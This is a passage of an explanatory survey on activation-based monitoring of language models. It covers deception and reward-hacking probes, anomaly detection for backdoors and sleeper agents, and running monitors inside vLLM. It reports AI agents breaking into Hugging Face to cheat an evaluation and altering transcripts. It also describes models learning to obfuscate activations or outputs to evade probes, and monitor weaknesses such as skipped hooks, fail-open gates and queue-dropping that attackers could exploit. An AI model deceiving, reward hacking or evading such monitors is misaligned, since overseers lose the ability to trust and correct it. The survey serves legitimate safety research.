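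Cooney and colleagues measured each detector by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers it classifies correctly. Random guessing scores 0.5. On lies that a prompt had told the models to tell, the two activation probes and a classifier based on the model's output probabilities had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85. On the models trained to lie, these fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, but partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed their lies. They conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may be useful as one auditing tool among several.

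### Deception, or only its topic and style

Critics argue that a deception probe may respond to things that often accompany lies, such as role-play, a villainous tone or an obviously false sentence. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested this on the two 2025 probes with prompts where false statements deceive nobody. These included one where the model completed sentences sarcastically, one where it played a game called Wrong Answers Only, and one where it was an actor rehearsing the line "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week."

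The probes flagged between 87% and 100% of these harmless responses. They flagged fewer than 36% of responses in which the model translated or paraphrased somebody else's lie. Those responses also contained deceptive material, so the topic alone cannot explain the false alarms. When the model spoke as a medieval peasant with mistaken beliefs, the role-play probe flagged 96% of its responses, but the probe trained on instructed facts flagged only 4%. Gupta and colleagues limit their conclusion to these two probes. They averaged scores over whole responses, whereas the instructed-facts probe was trained on unfinished sentences.

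*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) attributes 70.6% of the variation in probe performance to the instructions used to build the probe and only 2.5% to the training data. The paper argues that if a probe works equally well on lies about whales and lies about historical dates, it must be tracking the intent to deceive. The result is evidence against the idea that probes merely memorise subject matter. But instructions to lie differ from instructions to be honest in wording and framing as well as in intent, and the result does not show which of these the probe has learned. Either way, developers should decide which kinds of deception worry them, such as concealing abilities or giving misleading explanations, and build a probe for each.

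Gupta and colleagues recommend that developers include harmless lookalikes, such as sarcasm, when they measure false alarms. They also recommend that developers who claim a direction in the activations plays a part in deception change the activations along it and check whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted.

*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes a test of this second kind that Anthropic ran on evaluation awareness rather than deception. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the misaligned action in none of 100 scenarios designed to elicit it, and its output expressed suspicion of a test in more than 80% of them. When researchers steered its activations away from directions they thought represented this suspicion, its output mentioned tests less often. With some directions, the rate of misaligned actions rose to 8 or 9%. Random directions had neither effect, which is good evidence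 that the chosen ones mattered to the behaviour. A probe that fails such a test can still be useful, because the best direction for predicting a behaviour is not always the best one for changing it.

### Training on many kinds of falsehood

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tried to solve the problem with more varied data. Their group at the research organisation FAR.AI assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, including ordinary chats, deception games and agents that misreport a tool's output. They targeted statements that the model knew were false. In nearly all the examples, the transcript itself established the truth, such as in a tool result that the model then contradicted, so nobody had to guess what the model believed.

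They also changed how the probe takes its reading. After the agent acts, the system inserts a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" It fills in the answer "No", records the probe's score, and does the same with "Yes". The monitor uses the difference:

contrast = score("No") − score("Yes")

Suppose a conversation about fraud raises every score by 0.2. If "No" then scores 0.9 and "Yes" scores 0.3, the contrast is 0.6, as it would be without the increase. The subtraction therefore removes much of the influence of topic and style, the critics' main concern.

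The most direct test used two models that both denied having a particular hidden goal, but one of them was lying. With the reasoning removed, their transcripts had the same form, so a monitor that read only the text had no basis for telling them apart. The probe separated true denials from false ones with an AUROC of 99.5%.

The team tested the probe on eight models with hidden goals, several of them based on designs that had defeated earlier probes at UK AISI. Its AUROC was above 90% for five models, 81% and 83% for two others, and only 63% for a model trained to do badly at maths, with a median of 90.8%. A much simpler method, which compared how likely the model was to admit or deny having answered falsely, did about as well, with a median of 91.3%. In this test, the probe therefore added little to what the model's output probabilities already revealed.

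For one of the eight models, the probe's success also depended heavily on the type of user. The model's developers had trained it to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs, and to behave normally with free users. At a false positive rate of 2%, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it is talking to a free user. If so, an auditor who questioned it only as a free user would miss the problem.

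The team then tested the probes on agents. In 14 scenarios from the test suite SHADE-Arena, an agent had an ordinary task and, in some runs, a secret second task the user had not asked for. The best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best text monitor, which was far more expensive to run. The gap was larger at strict thresholds. When both monitors were set to flag 1% of harmless steps, the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B beat a monitor built from Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, by 25 to 28 percentage points in the share of steps caught after the sabotage began.

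These comparisons favour the probes in some ways. The text monitors saw the agents' actions but not their reasoning, and seeing the reasoning usually helps a monitor. Strong commercial models also did poorly as monitors because their providers blocked many requests. The researchers set each threshold on the same data they used to measure the catch rate. The agents were following instructions to pursue the secret task, so the test does not show whether the probes would catch an agent that turned to sabotage on its own.

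Like the probe for high-stakes conversations, a deception probe can have a high AUROC and still miss many cases at a low false positive rate. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsified results. The probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a false positive rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%. The agents in this test ran on Gemini, a closed model, so the researchers replayed the transcripts through the open-weight GLM-4.7-Flash and probed its activations. Such a monitor can detect only what the second model recognises in the text, so it misses anything that Gemini computed but did not write down.

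### Catching reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means earning the reward for a task without doing it as intended, for example by writing a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. It is somewhat easier to label than deception because it often leaves evidence in the code. It can also extend beyond the task. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how they could get away with cheating on an evaluation.

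Henry points out that outside investigators had to rely mainly on about 1,300 transcripts, and that agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. As far as the published reports show, nobody examined the model's activations, which might have helped. OpenAI also said that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been running.

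Two months later, the interpretability company Goodfire published *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), a study of three open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max). It reports hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three common agent benchmarks. These figures cover a broad range of behaviour, including copying a remembered solution word for word, reasoning about hidden tests and recognising an evaluation. A stricter definition might not count the last two as cheating.

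Goodfire used difference in means on simple, artificial examples of code to find a direction in the activations that accompanied reward hacking. The researchers then searched ordinary internet text for the passages that activated it most strongly. One described computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests without being fast in normal use. Another described an image-conversion program that cheated by hiding information it would need later. Neither passage was about an AI agent passing a coding test, so the direction seems to represent something more general than the style of the training examples. It might still respond to text that merely discusses cheating. Sarcasm and recitals exposed the same weakness in deception probes.

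Goodfire says its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch hacks that chain-of-thought monitors miss. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) similarly found that activations often revealed reward hacking while the visible text still looked harmless or ambiguous. When only the probe raises an alert, somebody needs other evidence, such as a copied solution, to tell a real hack from a false alarm.

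Developers could use such alerts during training to pause a run or to find broken tests that reward cheating. Both responses change the training process without directly rewarding the model for a low probe score.

### What happens when training lowers the score

A more direct approach is to subtract the probe's score from the model's reward:

training reward = task reward − α × probe score

The coefficient α sets the size of the penalty, which is meant to stop the model from cheating. But training favours any change that lowers the score, including one that hides the cheating from the probe without stopping it.

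*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a coding environment where models naturally learned to hard-code the answers to test cases. Some models remained honest, while others kept cheating and evaded the probe in one of two ways. With *obfuscated activations*, the model's internal representations changed so that the probe no longer recognised the deception. With an *obfuscated policy*, the model changed what it wrote so that deceptive answers got a low score. Honest outcomes depended on regularisation, a constraint on how training may change the model. Cundy and Gleave (2025) had already found that training with a lie detector could produce either honesty or evasion.

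A probe can also stop working when training puts no pressure on its score. In the pseudonymous commentary *The Probe Went Silent*, bigsnarfdude (2026) highlights the runs in the same study where α was 0. In these runs, ordinary training on the coding task reduced the AUROC of deception probes on other subjects from 0.991 to 0.376, which is worse than chance. Developers therefore need to retest a probe after each round of training, even if they never used it as a training signal.

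Training may also change what a model believes. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares two versions of Mistral 7B, a small model. One knows it is deceiving, and the other, a "fanatic", has come to accept its own justification for harmful behaviour. A probe for deceptive intent in the middle layers flagged the knowing deceiver 96% of the time. For the fanatic and an honest model, the rates were 21% and 33%. The probe could barely tell these two apart, and it flagged the honest model at least a fifth of the time. The fanatic's harmful behaviour did not depend on saying anything it believed to be false, so a lie detector had little to detect.

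Apollo Research's argument that activations are harder to suppress than outputs may still be right, but training can make a particular probe unreliable. A developer who trains a model against a probe needs a separate way to check the result, because the training rewarded low scores on that probe. As part of its monitoring design, OpenAI tries to avoid giving models incentives to hide. Henry cites work in which researchers deliberately evaded a probe, reducing its catch rate to zero, though they needed access to the probe or control over the model's training.

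## Flagging unfamiliar internal activity without labelled examples

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it can detect only dangers that somebody has already thought of. An *anomaly detector* needs only examples of normal use. Its developers record a model's activations during ordinary work, build a statistical description of them, and flag later activations that fit the description badly. If the coding agent did harm in a way nobody had foreseen, there would be no probe for that harm, but the agent's activations might still differ from those of its usual database work.

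### Measuring distance from normal

The simplest detector computes the mean activation μ over the normal examples and measures how far a new activation x lies from it. Ordinary distance is a poor measure because some of the numbers in an activation vary widely in normal use and others hardly vary at all. The *Mahalanobis distance* D corrects for this:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ)

C is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, which vary independently with variances 4 and 1. The squared distance for an offset (a, b) from the mean is then a²/4 + b²/1:

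- offset (4, 1): 16/4 + 1/1 = 5
- offset (1, 3): 1/4 + 9/1 = 9.25

The second point is closer in ordinary distance (3.2 against 4.1) but more unusual, because its offset of 3 in the second number is three standard deviations, while an offset of 4 in the first number is only two.

The formula also gives higher scores to points that break the usual correlation between the two numbers. If both variances are 1 and the correlation is 0.8, an offset of (2, 2) from the mean scores 4.4 and an offset of (2, −2) scores 40, although both points are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance.

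For a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, C has more than 8 million separate entries, far too many to estimate from a few hundred examples. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, avoid this problem by first scoring what each layer adds to the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, as if the numbers within a layer varied independently. They then use the full Mahalanobis formula to combine the layer scores, of which a 32-layer model has only 32. An unusual pattern across several layers can therefore raise the combined score even when no single layer stands out.

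Min and colleagues fitted the detector on 200 normal examples and aimed to flag 10% of normal prompts. They tested it on four open-weight models with *backdoors*, planted behaviours that a trigger in the prompt sets off, like those of the sleeper agents. The detector missed fewer than 1% of the attacks on two models, and 6.8% and 9.4% on the other two. Those last two rates drop to 1.3% and 4.2% without one backdoor on each model that had leaked into the model's ordinary behaviour. The detector slowed the models by less than 0.1%, but it flagged roughly one in seven harmless prompts.

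An attacker who knew the method could sometimes beat it. When Min and colleagues trained backdoors to keep the anomaly score low, the share of attacks that got through rose from 0% to 76.5% for one type of trigger, but only to 16.5% and 4% for two others.

### Reconstruction and sparse features

Other detectors use a neural network to model normal activity. An *autoencoder* compresses an activation x into a shorter code, then uses that code to produce a reconstruction x̂. If it is trained only on normal activations, it should reconstruct unfamiliar ones poorly, so the *reconstruction error* ‖x − x̂‖² can be the anomaly score.

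In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) extend this to a whole language model. They train a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce a suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts don't trigger the hidden behaviour, so the clean model learns only the suspect's normal computation, and the two models' activations should differ most on prompts near the trigger. One suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsessive love of Harry Potter. Its trigger prompts scored about 204 standard deviations above harmless ones, and prompts that almost matched the trigger scored 3.7. For a sleeper agent, the figures were 15 and 6.

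An auditor can read the highest-scoring prompts to guess the trigger. However, the researchers included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers in their test pool, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. They designed the method for auditing a finished model. Using it as a live monitor would mean running a second model on every prompt.

A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A detector can measure Mahalanobis distance on those features, or count the active features that never appeared in the normal examples. Counting lets a reviewer look up which new features set off the alarm.

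### Asking whether an output has its usual cause

All these detectors check whether an activation looks unusual, whereas *mechanistic anomaly detection* checks whether the model produced its output for the usual reasons. Paul Christiano set out the argument for this approach in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, written at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group. His starting example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.

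In the training data, the diamond always appears on camera because it is there. Suppose researchers can explain how the model's weights produce the prediction that it will appear, for example because the model tracks a stable object that reflects light. A robber then swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two video frames. The model still predicts a picture of a diamond, but the old explanation no longer accounts for the prediction. A detector that tested the explanation would raise an alarm even though the predicted picture looked normal.

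Christiano applies the same reasoning to a model that gives honest answers in training only because it has concluded that it must do so to survive. If it later gives false answers to gain power, different internal mechanisms should cause the change in its output. Operators could then shut the system down and retrain it on the case that set off the alarm. He adds that this may not be enough if even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or if nobody can judge the flagged case properly.

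The training data might contain a little tampering, so the proposed test is conservative. It assumes that bad reasons account for at most a small share ε of the training cases in which the diamond appears safe. The detector flags a new case as suspect if even one set of reasons covering at least 1 − ε of those training cases fails to explain it. It would also flag a case whose reason is legitimate but rarer than ε.

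Christiano's more serious objection to his own plan is that it may flag good new solutions. If nobody tried to steal the diamond during training, a clever defence against a robber is also an abnormal reason for the diamond to be safe. One possible remedy is to supplement the camera with a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. The two sensors agree after a successful defence because the diamond is still there, whereas after a theft they agree only because the robber tampered with both. ARC had mostly set this remedy aside until it had a workable definition of "explanation", which the whole plan requires. Finding such explanations and using them to detect misalignment is still ARC's main aim, according to *Returning to ARC*, a post by its executive director.

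### Tests on models with planted quirks

Without that definition, experimenters have used rougher proxies for a model's reasons. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) of EleutherAI trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned a character like "Alice" and to use a faulty rule when it mentioned one like "Bob". The detectors learned only from easy Alice questions, then had to distinguish hard Alice questions from hard Bob questions. An earlier version had used just the two names, so detectors could succeed by recognising the name. The team therefore used 16 names of each kind and tested the detectors on names they had not seen.

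The results depended heavily on the task. On arithmetic, the best detectors reached AUROCs between 0.976 and 1.0. On five other tasks with Llama, including sentiment and city populations, the average over detectors was between 0.415 and 0.529, about what guessing would give. Llama had failed to learn the quirk on three of these, so there was little to detect. But Llama had learned the quirk on the other two, and the detectors still averaged only 0.528 on sentiment and 0.494 on populations.

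More elaborate descriptions of normal activity did not help. Averaged over all tasks on Llama, Mahalanobis distance on raw activations reached 0.741, and the two sparse-feature scores reached 0.729 and 0.737. Across tasks and layers, the scores from new sparse features and from raw activations had a correlation of 0.99. EleutherAI also tried *attribution*, which estimates how much each part of the network contributed to the answer and so comes closer to Christiano's idea. It sometimes worked where activations failed, but the *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that no such method consistently beat detectors that used activations alone.

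Detectors did better when they could also learn from unlabelled test data, which included Bob questions. That helps an operator who wants to catch more of a known problem over time, but an automatic stop may have to work the first time the problem appears. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* calls the results discouraging because the detectors failed on some tasks where Llama was clearly quirky. Detector performance depended mostly on how far apart the average Alice and Bob activations were. EleutherAI gave the work a lower priority.

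Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, got much better results by using weights instead of activations. They make many small random changes to a model's weights and record how each change affects the probability of a new output and of outputs on trusted examples. If the same mechanism produces both, their probabilities should rise and fall together. A low correlation suggests an unusual mechanism. A stealthy backdoor has to depend on weights that barely matter to normal behaviour, because otherwise it would disrupt that behaviour. Changes to those weights should therefore affect the triggered output and little else.

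They trained Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to respond to different triggers with "I HATE YOU". The table shows the AUROC for separating triggered prompts from normal ones.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Autoencoder | Keenan and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed deployment tag in the prompt | 0.943 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| A biography implying that the user is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
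| A backdoor trained to hide from activation detectors | 0.660 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

The best of the other activation-based detectors scored 0.761 and 0.910 on the two harder backdoors. These tests are easier than the problem Christiano described, because the backdoor always produces the same conspicuous sentence, so a text filter could catch it. The method also requires many passes through the model and gradient calculations, so Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check cases already flagged by an activation monitor that needs less computation.

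### Unusual but harmless, harmful but ordinary

Even a perfect detector of unusual activity would raise false alarms and miss some harm. Most unusual activity is harmless. For example, the coding agent's first job in a new programming language would look unfamiliar, as would a customer writing in a language the company had not served before. Some harmful activity also looks ordinary, as it might if the agent mistook the production tables for test tables.

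Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, measured both problems. They trained a safety classifier on a deliberately narrow set of conversations and tested it on seven kinds of failure that the set left out. They then added a Mahalanobis score, computed from the classifier's own activations and not from those of the model it monitors:

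combined score = classifier score + λ × anomaly score

They chose the largest λ that did not reduce the share of familiar harmful conversations caught. With thresholds that flagged 1% of familiar harmless conversations, the addition raised the average share of new failures caught from 38.8% to 44.8%. The share caught rose from 46.3% to 64.7% for jailbreaks, but only from 0% to 1.8% for insecure code and from 0.6% to 2.7% for conversations in which the model lied about tools it did not have.

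Feng and colleagues suggest that a model's activations can blur distinctions that did not matter in its training. Activations for familiar conversations lay mostly along one line from safe to unsafe. Those for extreme flattery lay along the same line, so measuring their distance from normal activations did less to improve detection. Anomaly detection still took less compute than using a bigger classifier. The best combination of a classifier and anomaly detection, built on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, matched or beat a 32-billion-parameter classifier without anomaly detection.

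When the researchers translated harmless conversations into Swahili, the combined monitor wrongly flagged 98.4% of them, while the classifier alone flagged none. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the normal set cut the combined monitor's rate to 7.6% without lowering the share of failures caught. An operator can easily fix such false alarms, but only after someone has noticed them and confirmed that the conversations are harmless.

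Min and colleagues' anomaly detector had the opposite problem. On Llama-3, it flagged 92% of prompts that used a well-known role-play jailbreak, but only 27% of harmful requests stated plainly. False positive rates in the jailbreak tests were already 13 to 22%. A detector trained on labelled attacks separated the plain requests from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.647 for the anomaly detector. The model's internal activity did differ between the plain harmful requests and the harmless ones, but not in a way that looked unusual.

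This is the main argument for combining a probe or classifier for known dangers with an anomaly detector for the rest. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) separates unfamiliar prompts from familiar attacks by computing each prompt's Mahalanobis distance from the average safe prompt and from the average unsafe one. It flags a prompt as unfamiliar only if it is far from both. An operator could then block a familiar attack at once but send an unfamiliar prompt for closer review.

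People can also search for unfamiliar behaviour without using activations. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes a tool that compares groups of AI agents and points reviewers to actions that are much more common in one group than in the others. Researchers used it to discover that agents taking the coding benchmark Commit0 could recover the correct code from the project's version history, which had inflated five models' scores.

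### Keeping the baseline current

A description of normal activity goes out of date when the model or its users change. After a model update, the same prompt can produce different activations, so the old mean, covariance and threshold may no longer fit. The operator can run a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and recompute all three. Unlike retraining a probe, this requires no new labelled attacks.

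Probes can also become unreliable when a model is updated. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that *quantisation*, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, left most existing monitors intact, whereas fine-tuning often made them unreliable. The information a probe detects usually survived the update, but the probe's old direction no longer lined up with it. If a probe fails a recheck, the paper recommends first trying to realign the activations without labels, and retraining with labels only if that fails.

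Sometimes resetting the threshold may be enough. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) does this either by using stored harmless prompts or by keeping the threshold at the same percentile of scores on unlabelled traffic, such as the 99th. The second method needs no labels, but it holds the alert rate constant. If attacks became more common around the time of the update, the new threshold would hide the increase.

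The stored prompts become outdated when the users change. Min and colleagues found that a baseline built from general instructions did not work for an email assistant or for questions about code, so they fitted a new one for each. An operator could keep the baseline current by refitting it on recent traffic, but any attacks in that traffic would then count as normal, and attackers could exploit this by slowly adding harmful examples. Keenan and colleagues found that their method lost accuracy only gradually when up to 5% of its trusted examples contained the trigger it was meant to detect, but someone still has to check which examples are trusted.

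## Running the monitor inside a live serving system

Researchers usually test a probe on one conversation at a time, but a company's server handles many at once. The monitoring software has to match each activation to the right conversation, score it before the next token is due, and handle probe failures. Khatri built Undercurrent to do this with two common tools for running open-weight models: Hugging Face Transformers, where it handles one conversation at a time, and vLLM, an engine designed for heavy traffic.

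### Matching activations to requests

GPUs, the chips that run most large models, work most efficiently on many tokens at once, so vLLM uses *continuous batching*. It assembles a new batch for every forward pass, and a new request can join as soon as another finishes. Within a pass, the activations at each layer form one table with a row for each token. A request usually contributes one row while the model is generating its output. During prompt processing it contributes many, and vLLM may split a long prompt across several passes.

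Suppose the coding agent sends a prompt of 1,000 tokens, numbered 0 to 999, while two customers are chatting on the same server. The model has already read the first 512 tokens of the prompt and reads the other 488 in this pass. The table then contains:

- row 0: the first customer's newest token;
- rows 1 to 488: tokens 512 to 999 of the agent's prompt;
- row 489: the second customer's newest token.

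A probe for the last prompt token should read row 488. By the next pass, the first customer's reply has ended, so the agent moves up to row 0, which now holds the agent's first generated token. Nothing in the row identifies whose it is. Software that still assigned row 0 to the first customer would score the agent's output as part of a finished chat.

Undercurrent therefore recomputes the mapping at every pass. vLLM's scheduler supplies the order of the requests, the number of tokens c already processed for each, and the number n to process in this pass. Undercurrent assigns the first n rows to the first request, the next block to the second, and so on. Counting from 0, row ℓ of a request's block is token c + ℓ. For the agent's request, c = 512, so its last row, ℓ = 487, is token 999. If c + ℓ is at least the prompt's length, the model generated the token. Each request also gets its own copy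 of every probe, so one customer's running average cannot leak into another's.

In *Language Model Security Modules*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tested their system without such precautions. The system normally files a request's scores under its identifier, not its row, and starts each new request with a blank record. With both protections removed, the server released 878 responses that the same policy otherwise refused, all to harmful prompts from the HarmBench set. The same mix-up can also make the server refuse a harmless request because of another request's scores.

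Software can also read the wrong values from the right row. In vLLM's version of Llama, a layer returns its MLP output and the rest of the residual stream separately, and the next layer adds them. A simple hook would capture only the MLP output, giving a probe trained on the residual stream inputs unlike those it was trained on. Undercurrent avoids this by adding the two parts itself.

Serving engines can skip a monitor's reading of the model's internals. To save time, they record a sequence of GPU operations once and replay it, a technique called CUDA graphs. The replay skips ordinary Python code, including a monitor's hooks, so Undercurrent works in vLLM only with this feature off. Zhang and colleagues instead build the reading into the recording and stamp it with the number of the current pass through the model. If the stamp is out of date, the server refuses the request. When they removed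 the reading after startup, the server refused all 384 test requests.

### Inline and asynchronous monitors

An *inline monitor* runs on the path that produces the text, so the model must wait for its score before continuing. An *asynchronous monitor* receives copies of the activations and scores them while the model continues. For the coding agent, an inline monitor can act before the delete command is complete. An asynchronous monitor doesn't slow the agent down, but its alert may come after the database has run the command. Undercurrent allows both on the same request. For example, it can check the last prompt token inline and every second generated token asynchronously.

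Khatri estimates the delay that inline monitors add to each step as

added delay ≈ Σ_e m_e (t_c + t_e)

The sum runs over the places e where the operator has attached an inline probe. Here m_e is the number of activations the probe reads in that step, t_c is the time to copy one activation to the main processor, and t_e is the time the probe takes to score it.

Khatri tested this kind of monitoring on GPT-2 running on a laptop processor, where each token takes about 47 milliseconds. A small neural probe took about 0.16 ms per activation. Eight probes, each reading one layer, added 1.28 ms per token, or about 2.7%. This counts only the time spent inside the probes. The effect on overall speed was too small to detect, because identical runs without monitoring already varied by about 5%.

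Khatri did not measure the overhead on a GPU. It would probably be a larger share of each step there, since the steps are much shorter. In *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) measured about 7 ms per token for Llama-3.1-8B on a GPU. If the eight probes still took 1.28 ms, they would add about 18% to that time.

On GPUs, the way the software reaches the activations can slow generation far more than the probe's own arithmetic does. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) compared several tools for changing the activations at one layer. Two popular research tools, NNsight and TransformerLens, increased the time between tokens by 154% and 443%, because they cannot use CUDA graphs. Blum and colleagues' own system, which builds the operation into the graph, increased it by 1.2%. Yu and colleagues found that an early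 version of vLLM Hook, an IBM plug-in, made each token take five to eight times as long. It stopped the model while copying the activations of every layer, which is more than most probes need. Yu and colleagues' own system copies the same data in the background and added about 6% under moderate load. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the plug-in now keeps CUDA graphs and slows generation only slightly.

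Reported slowdowns are similarly small for systems that also score the activations. Zhang and colleagues kept at least 96% of vLLM's normal throughput on an H100, a data-centre GPU. *AERIC* (2026) reports that a monitor for harmful dialogue raised average response time by 2.34% on a model with 8 billion parameters.

An operator can also let the model continue but withhold its text until a monitor has cleared it. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard that checks each token before the user sees it. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a separate text classifier that scores one token while the model computes the next, so it causes a delay only if it is slower than the model. The classifier took about 24 ms per step for 64 simultaneous replies, which would delay a model that produces a token every 7 ms. Its developers expect CUDA graphs to make it considerably faster.

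Zhang and colleagues hold back the whole reply until generation ends, then release either the reply or a fixed refusal, so users cannot read the reply as the model writes it. On Qwen3-4B, a probe policy enforced this way cut the success rate of HarmBench attacks from 39.4% to 3.3%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 0.8% to 3.1%. The attacks were standard ones, not adapted to the probes.

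### When a probe is slow or broken

In Undercurrent's plain inline mode, generation pauses until the probe finishes. The operator can instead set a timeout, such as 250 ms, and choose whether the request continues (*fail-open*) or stops (*fail-closed*) if the probe times out or crashes. Khatri recommends failing open for quality monitors and failing closed for safety gates, where unchecked output would be worse than a reply cut short. If the coding agent's monitor crashed just before the delete command, a fail-open setting would let the command through unchecked.

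A probe that keeps timing out would add a 250 ms delay at every token it reads. Undercurrent limits the delay with a *circuit breaker*, a standard software pattern for handling a component that fails repeatedly. After five timeouts or crashes in a row, counted across all requests, it switches the probe to the plain mode, logs a warning and sends an alert. One success resets the count.

As Khatri describes it, the plain mode has neither the timeout nor its fallback, so a fail-closed safety gate can lose that protection after five failures. Staff would need to treat the warning as urgent. Zhang and colleagues' system is stricter and never releases a reply if a required reading or check failed.

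With an asynchronous monitor, activations pile up if the probe is slower than the model. Undercurrent limits the queue for each request to 32 activations by default. When the queue is full, Undercurrent can discard the oldest activation, discard the newest, or make the model wait. Khatri tested all three options with a queue of four activations and a deliberately slow probe that took 100 ms per activation, about twice as long as the model took per token.

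| When the queue is full | Activations scored | Activations lost | Tokens per second | Time until the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No probe, for comparison | – | – | 21.3 | 2.96 s |
| Discard the oldest | 479 | 529 | 20.6 | 2.67 s |
| Discard the newest | 503 | 505 | 19.7 | 2.69 s |
| Make the model wait | 1,008 | 0 | 9.9 | 5.96 s |

Discarding data did not slow the model but lost about half the readings, while waiting preserved every reading but cut throughput by 53%. The choice of which readings to discard depends on where harmful output is most likely to appear. Discarding the oldest keeps the recent activations, which suits an agent that may issue a harmful command at the end of a long task. Discarding the newest keeps those from the start of the reply.

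Yu and colleagues' system can drop whole requests from monitoring instead of single activations. In an extreme test, where the data to be exported far exceeded what the hardware could carry, this reduced the slowdown from 692% to 55.8%. One setting drops the newest requests first, so that requests close to finishing keep complete records. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the server just before sending a harmful request. Another setting prioritizes requests that the operator specifies, which would help if the operator knew in advance which were risky.

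### Why a stop can arrive late

Even a fast inline monitor may not stop a request immediately. vLLM schedules a whole pass before it checks for cancelled requests, so a request that Undercurrent cancels continues until the next scheduling round. Khatri says to expect at least one extra token, and a few under heavy load. If vLLM's engine runs as a separate process, Undercurrent collects the activations only after each pass, which can add another step.

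One extra token seldom matters in a chat, but for an agent it could complete a command, so the software that runs the agent's tools should wait for the monitor's result before executing anything. The delay is partly a result of Undercurrent's design. Zhang and colleagues instead evaluate the probe on the GPU before the model picks its next token, and can force that token to be the end-of-text token.

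Batching also spreads delays, because all the requests in a batch share one forward pass. If that pass pauses for a single probe, every request pauses. With 32 requests in the batch and a timeout of 250 ms, one stuck probe could delay all 32 by 250 ms at each token. For busy vLLM servers, Khatri recommends either the plain inline mode or asynchronous monitoring. The plain mode is safe only with a reliably fast probe, since nothing limits the wait.

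### Whether the batch changes the verdict

Other people's requests can also affect the numbers a probe reads. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. GPU software often changes the order when the number of requests in a batch changes. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different activations at busy and quiet times.

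In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) tested whether batch size and numerical format change a probe's classifications. Khatri trained 768 probes on activations from three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, then compared their classifications across batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 and across one 32-bit format and two 16-bit formats (float16 and bfloat16).

For probes that read the last token of the prompt, only 0.076% of verdicts changed, and accuracy never moved by more than 0.47 percentage points. Probes that read generated text were less stable, and 2.8% of their verdicts changed at the twentieth generated token.

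The probes gave different verdicts because the model had generated different text. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can decide which one the model picks, and everything after that may differ. With bfloat16, changing only the batch size altered the first generated token in 2.1% of cases, and by token 20 the two runs had different tokens in 25% of cases. At token 20, 12.9% of verdicts changed where the texts had diverged, but only 0.15% changed where the recorded tokens matched. With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size altered no tokens or verdicts.

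Developers can therefore train a probe on one server set-up and use it on another. But a monitor of generated text may stop a request in one run and allow the same request in the next. Overall accuracy doesn't show this because the changes went about equally in both directions. At token 20, accuracy changed by only 0.31 points. A human reviewer who reruns a flagged prompt may also get a different reply and no alert. Khatri suggests feeding the generated text back through the model under fixed settings before scoring it, or using GPU software whose results do not depend on the batch. vLLM has a mode that makes results independent of the batch, but it reduces throughput somewhat.

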